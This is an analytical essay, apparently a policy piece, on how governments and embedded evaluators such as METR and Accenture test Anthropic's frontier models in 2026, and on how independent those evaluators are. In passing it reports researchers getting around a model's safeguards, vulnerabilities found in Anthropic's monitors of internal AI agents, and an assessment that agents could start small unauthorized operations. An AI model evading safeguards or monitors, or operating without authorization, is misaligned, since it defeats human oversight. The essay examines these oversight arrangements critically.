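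The government acted because Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this revealed nothing dangerous, since several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company still trained a new classifier to block the technique. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

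The US government can stop a model, but when it did so in June, it acted under export law, after release, and based on another company's research. CAISI's tests may have helped to get the models back online. This process is unsatisfactory for anyone who wants predictable rules, whether or not the government was right to worry. Anthropic reached much the same conclusion and called for regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. In the meantime, it promised the government expanded early access to any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for the tests. It did not say who would decide which models qualify.

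The government's informal influence also seems to have grown over the summer. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report from July, cites two unnamed people who said the administration had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases.

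### Claude Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic released the next pair, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, on September 1, 2026. The Financial Times reported that the company had declined to give Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI for testing before release, although comparable American organizations had received it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time the institute had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. That claim is too broad if it includes models from before June 2024, but this does seem to have been the first missed evaluation since regular testing began.

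A government would particularly want to examine the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair says they had the strongest hacking abilities of any model the company had released. Fable 5.1 was on general release, so British officials could presumably use it like any other customer. But its safeguards block many of the tasks that UK AISI would want to test, and Anthropic had said in 2023 that auditors need more than a customer's access.

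Anthropic gave no public reason for leaving the institute out. In its launch announcement, it said only that Mythos 5.1 was available to some US organizations and that it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad "as quickly as possible". The same month, Anthropic gave the older Mythos 5 to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

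British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. In public, though, a Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that UK AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release a week earlier.

On September 24, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to hold new models back from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the administration wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before it shared the models with partners (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The official added that the developers were American companies and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model".

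This makes some sense, because a model that can find thousands of software flaws is dangerous to whoever hasn't patched them yet, and a government will want to protect its own systems first. The June order's 30-day window before release to "other trusted partners" also suggests that the US government gets access first. It is harder to see why a close ally's testers couldn't work at the same time, since UK AISI had handled unreleased models for two years. The claim about "every" model also fits poorly with the British test of GPT-6 Astra, unless American officials had already finished testing it.

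American pressure seems a likelier explanation than a wish to punish UK AISI for its August report, which had appeared only weeks before. The White House made the same request of OpenAI, whose model also appeared in that report, and no evidence suggests that Anthropic was retaliating. Anthropic still had a choice, since the White House reportedly only made a request. The company seems to have agreed to it, perhaps because it remembered what had happened in June.

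The gap may have extended to a second model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, was the second model Anthropic had withheld from UK AISI within a month. Neither company had confirmed this when the article appeared.

On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the White House had dropped its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, interpreted the change as a softer line on international safety work. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said that pre-release testing would continue and that Britain had worked closely with the United States to keep it. He said he was "very confident" that UK AISI would be able to test the latest models. But when Bloomberg asked whether the deal would last, he replied that a country relying on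 someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

His caution was justified. Anthropic doesn't choose UK AISI the way it would choose a contractor, and it can't replace the institute with a more lenient one after a critical report. British taxpayers fund the work. In these respects a government institute is about as independent as a tester can be, but that independence protects only its judgment of the models it receives. Anthropic can withhold a model, and in September another government apparently persuaded it to do so. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, though it would be hard to enforce against an American company whose own government objected.

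The United States is in a stronger position because the companies are under its jurisdiction, and it is expanding its oversight. Google, Microsoft and xAI have also agreed to pre-release reviews in the US, and on October 9 Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. But an administration can use an institute that answers to it as a tool of trade or foreign policy, which threatens the institute's independence in a different way than company funding does.

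Anthropic released its next models in this line, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on November 9. It is unclear whether UK AISI tested them before release. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invites organizations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply to use Mythos 5.2. That may widen access, but organizations that apply after the launch get the model too late to influence the decision to release it.

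## Evaluators inside the company, and whether they are independent

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models from inside the company. In October it gave six employees of METR, the nonprofit that had reviewed its Risk Reports, nearly the same access as its own staff. METR takes no money from Anthropic, and in November it published a finding that must have been unwelcome to the company. But Anthropic selected both evaluators, decides how much they see, and can redact some of what METR writes.

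### The September promise and the October terms

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026).

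Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. The evaluators have similar access but lack the examiners' authority. A bank examiner works for a public body that can order the bank to change its practices, and the bank can't replace an examiner with a friendlier one.

Anthropic's argument for putting evaluators inside the company is that it can't publish some safety information. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of this information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, including details of computing power and training. Anthropic's solution is to show this material to outsiders, who report their conclusions to the public. That can work only if the outsiders are free to report bad news.

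Two days before Anthropic announced its terms, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its unnamed sources said the companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at a competitor at the same time. The bar on working for a competitor seems like an ordinary professional precaution, but having employees watch could do real damage, since an engineer may be less frank with an evaluator when a colleague is present.

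The companies have some reason to worry about leaks. METR's *Updates* page records that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Another of Reuters' sources raised the harder problem that the information a company most wants to protect is often what an evaluator needs to judge the risk.

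The terms Anthropic announced on October 15 were better than a reader of the Reuters story might have expected. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has company equipment and workspace, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions, but only within categories of sensitive information set in advance.

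However, Anthropic decides whether a passage falls within a category, and the categories may cover a lot. Suppose METR wants to show that a new model improved because AI did much of the research, and not because Anthropic trained it with more computing power. The natural evidence is the amount of computing power behind each model in a series. Anthropic regards those figures as commercially sensitive, so METR might be able to publish its conclusion but not the numbers needed to check it.

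METR's main protection is that it can tell readers about the redactions. Under the approach to risk assessment it published on October 14, METR may disclose that a company has redacted something and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. This stops a company from passing off a heavily cut report as a complete one, though readers still can't see the missing evidence.

These terms are clearly better than the previous ones, which let Anthropic veto METR's reviews. Jurkovic and colleagues, who had only the internal version of the August Risk Report to work from, expected future terms to be different.

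METR's terms are also better than anyone else's. Anthropic is working with Accenture and SecureBio, and is in early talks with Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. By Anthropic's own account, its other evaluators get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. (OpenAI reached agreements with four embedded assessors in November, METR among them, and may ask them to delay publication as well as redact.)

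Good access does not guarantee a good evaluation. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, made this point at a conference on the day of Anthropic's announcement. She said evaluators need expertise suited to the system they are testing and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. Testing a model alone can also mislead, because the software around it affects what it can do. A weaker model with better software may outperform a stronger one.

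### METR's study of the pace of research

METR's first major product from its time inside Anthropic was a November 2026 assessment of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. The work ran from August 12 to October 29, starting two months before Anthropic announced the new terms. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff. METR held around fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

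METR measured Anthropic's progress using the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR found that this number had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR's analysis choices matter at least as much as the statistical error. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative methods, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations for the drop. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or other companies may tune their models to the benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Only the first explanation would be a reason to doubt the headline figure.

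METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where an answer is clearly right or wrong, and it is unclear how much of the gain carries over to messier work. AP (2026) summarized the result more broadly, saying that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before.

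*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. On the simplest reading, if the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase and the pace without it would be 1.2. AI would then be making research about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI (2 ÷ 1.2), which is large but short of a doubling. METR thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

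Outsiders can check little of this. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is legitimate, especially given Anthropic's own argument for caution, because evidence about how to accelerate AI research could help every developer move faster. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

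The redactions matter more because the evidence is ambiguous. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about how to put it together. A second group of experts might reasonably reach a different answer, but none has seen the evidence. The public is therefore relying heavily on METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

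It is hard to tell whether the October terms would have produced a fuller report. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment, which sounds broader than the predefined categories it announced on October 15. Lorica also notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. The next assessment should be a better test of the new arrangement.

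### Accenture

Anthropic announced the Accenture arrangement on September 18. Accenture's evaluators will attack Anthropic's newest models to find weaknesses, assess whether the models behave as intended, and test safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Spread evenly, that is at least $200 million a year from each. By comparison, METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

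Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly. In the same announcement, it said the money should come from pooled or government sources, but neither exists yet. This candor is welcome, and somebody has to pay in the meantime. Still, Anthropic is one of the companies best placed to start a pooled fund, and it could presumably have put part of its $1 billion into one.

Accenture may have a more serious conflict of interest than the fee. It runs the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In December 2025 the two companies set up a joint business group around Claude, and Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained to use the model. Accenture makes money by helping clients adopt Claude, so if its evaluators found a new Claude model too dangerous to deploy, the finding would hurt their own firm's sales as well as Anthropic's.

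Anthropic's October announcement says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic, so it may meet the second requirement. But a firm can have a strong interest in a supplier's success without depending on it. An accounting firm that also sells consulting to the company it audits is in a similar position.

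Even so, there is a case for using Accenture, because a large firm can supply far more staff. METR covered eleven weeks of work with the equivalent of two and a half people, and an effort that small can't keep up with a company that releases models every few weeks. Accenture's size makes it more useful for routine testing, where others can repeat the work, than for judgments that the public has to take on trust.

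### Where the control lies

Calling an evaluator "independent" can mean several things, and an evaluator may be independent in one way but not in another:

| Test | METR | Accenture |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who pays | Donors, with free model use from Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who sets the scope | METR proposes questions, and Anthropic controls access | The two companies, with no common standard |
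| Who controls publication | METR, subject to Anthropic's redactions | Accenture has narrower rights than METR |
| Who can end the arrangement | Anthropic can withdraw access, but METR keeps its funding | Anthropic can withdraw access and the fees |
| What follows a bad finding | Publicity, with no legal duty on Anthropic to act | No legal duty to act, and perhaps less publicity |

METR does much better than Accenture on payment and publication, and only slightly better on the rest. In a September 2026 essay, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the writer SE Gyges raised questions about METR's staffing, its free access to models, its funding links and Anthropic's ability to revoke its access.

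METR's funding gives it a fairly good claim to independence. It relies mainly on donations from foundations and individuals, and its supporters include the UK government's AI Security Institute. It has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't take donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. The rule on its website doesn't mention former employees or investors, so it doesn't rule out every indirect link. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* adds that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments.

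METR accepts large quantities of free tokens, the units AI companies use to measure and charge for model use. It uses them for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. With $71 million in new commitments, it could probably buy a good deal of ordinary model use, but it could not buy access to unreleased models or internal data. Keeping that access is a much stronger reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic than the free tokens are.

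The staffing objection is harder to settle, because few people outside the AI companies know how to do this work. METR, which grew out of the Alignment Research Center team that tested Anthropic's models from 2022, also helped shape the sort of policy it now helps to check. It developed an early version of the idea that developers should tie their safeguards to measured capabilities. In September 2023, the month Anthropic issued its RSP, it published an explanation of why it found such policies promising. That might make METR patient with them, though its reviews of Anthropic's reports have not been especially gentle.

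METR says it tries to reduce conflicts of interest and discloses the remaining ones in its assessments. Disclosure helps readers decide how much to discount a report, but it doesn't let them know what a less connected evaluator would have written.

The best evidence for the objection about revocable access comes from METR. In February and March 2026 it ran a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating without human knowledge or permission. At any point before approving the release of its non-public information, a company could drop out without the public knowing. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledges that its work depends on strong relationships with the companies, and that this affected its decisions. It let companies withdraw privately partly for that reason, and set itself a relatively high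 bar for contesting redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

A reader commenting on the report concluded, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR stands by its findings and calls the pilot an excellent step forward, but says future assessments need clearer standards for disclosure. The findings were also serious, since METR thought the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small unauthorized operations, though not to make them hard to shut down.

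METR has probably gained some bargaining power since then. Anthropic has publicly promised embedded evaluators and named METR as one. It has also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic could still remove METR, but people would notice and ask why. However, a company could also let access shrink gradually, which is much harder for outsiders to see.

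Selection is a harder problem because METR can do nothing about it alone. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, while the UK's government testers reportedly did not get the model. Whatever the reason, Anthropic decides which outsiders examine its models and when. It could keep every promise it has made to METR and still give more of the work to an evaluator that is easier to deal with.

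In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026), published by Just Security, Evelyn Aswad asked whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Much depends on what happens after a bad finding, and the record so far is encouraging but limited. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In May METR (2026) wrote that the February Risk Report did not adequately support its own conclusion about automated research. METR kept its place after both findings, and Anthropic gave it wider access in October, though the company tied that step to its September promise and the White House accord.

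METR has agreed with Anthropic every time that the risk from the models it reviewed was low. Its criticisms have caused Anthropic some embarrassment and extra work, but none gave the company a reason to hold back a valuable model. If METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to release, it could publish that conclusion but could not stop the release. Nobody yet knows what Anthropic would do in that case if a competitor was about to launch a similar model.

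Anthropic thinks governments should help with much of this. EconoTimes reports that it has set a target date of December 15, 2026, for a proposal on how they could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Public funding would address the weakness in the Accenture arrangement. METR already has its own funding, so a legal right to remain inside the company would help it more.
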